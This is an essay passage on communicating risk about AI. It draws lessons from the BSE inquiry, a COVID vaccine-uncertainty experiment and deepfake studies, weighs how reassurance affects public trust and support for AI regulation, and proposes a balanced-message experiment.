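Reassurance also did harm before anyone discovered that it was wrong. The government had introduced measures in case BSE could infect people, but it did not explain that possibility to the public or to the people enforcing the measures. According to the BSE Inquiry, the widespread belief that human life was not at risk affected how rigorously the measures were enforced. Similarly, an engineer who has heard that an AI model is harmless may rush its safety tests, whatever the law requires.

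The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* describes mixed motives, a wish both to prevent consumer panic and to protect beef exports. But the inquiry did not think that individuals deserved criticism for following the general approach, according to the parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard's *BSE Inquiry Report* (2000). Well-meaning officials can therefore give false reassurance too. The Independent quotes the inquiry's advice that expert committees "should not water down" their assessments for fear of alarming the public.

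The inquiry's conclusion about public confidence is a judgment rather than a measurement. Later warnings would not obviously lose the most credibility, because a government known for understating risks should be more believable when it does issue a warning. But people might still ignore the warning if they had concluded that officials were incompetent, not just too optimistic.

An experiment from the COVID-19 pandemic tested how trust changes when a confident message proves wrong. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 British adults to imagine an announcement about a new vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, with an explanation of why officials couldn't be more precise. Everyone then learned that the figure was closer to 40%.

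Both groups trusted the official equally at first. After the bad news, trust was 0.34 standard deviations lower in the group that had read the confident announcement, even though 40% was outside the other group's range too. A confident message is worth the risk only if

trust gained at first > chance of being proved wrong × extra trust lost if that happens.

In this experiment, sounding confident did not increase trust at first. Even if it had increased trust by 0.05 standard deviations, which the data can't rule out, it would have been worthwhile only if the chance of being proved wrong was below about 15% (0.05 / 0.34). The announcements were hypothetical, though, and Batteux and colleagues cite an earlier study in which very vague statements of uncertainty did reduce trust. Giving a range and explaining it seems safer than saying "we are not sure".

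AI companies probably have less trust to lose than the British government had. The bigger danger is that election officials, scientists and safety institutes will lose trust, because people may need to believe their warnings later.

### Protecting trust without losing pressure for rules

Telling people that deceptive political deepfakes have been rare might make them less likely to doubt real videos and election results, but it might also weaken support for strict rules on advanced AI. In Jungherr and colleagues' experiment, reading about such deepfakes raised support for a temporary ban on powerful AI by nine points.

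Reassurance would not necessarily lower support by the same amount. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, the balanced article did not reduce support for restrictions on speech, so there was no sign of either the drawback or the benefit expected from the trade-off.

Facts about election security may avoid the problem, because they can raise confidence in the vote count without any claim about how dangerous AI is. Someone can believe that officials count paper ballots correctly and still want independent tests of advanced models. Reassurance about deepfakes is more likely to affect views of AI in general, as alarm about deepfakes does.

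Some of the lost support for rules might also have depended on a mistake. If people want to ban powerful AI only because they think fake videos decided the 2024 elections, correcting them would weaken the campaign for a ban but improve public judgment. Campaigners who think a ban is urgent may still prefer not to correct the mistake, but that would be dishonest and would risk their credibility when people found out.

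A balanced account is the most promising way to limit the trade-off. For deepfakes, it could include three facts: researchers found few deceptive political cases in 2024, fakes have improved greatly since then, and no comparable count exists yet for 2026. The date is essential because a claim that was true in 2024 could give false reassurance once it is out of date. For advanced AI, it would include a range of expert estimates and a description of what the safety tests can't detect. Such an account might well leave people worried enough to want rules.

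Nobody appears to have tested such an account of AI on both trust and support for regulation. Researchers could randomly assign people to read an alarming message, a reassuring one, a balanced one or an article on an unrelated subject. A week later, they would ask participants to judge whether clips were real or fake, rate their confidence in the vote count, and say whether they would support safety standards that raised the price of a chatbot. The experiment would need about 6,300 people in all to reliably detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups. The researchers would have to check beforehand that readers found the balanced message balanced. A smaller version with legislators and their staff would also be worth running, since a message that leaves voters' support for rules unchanged could still give officials a reason not to act.
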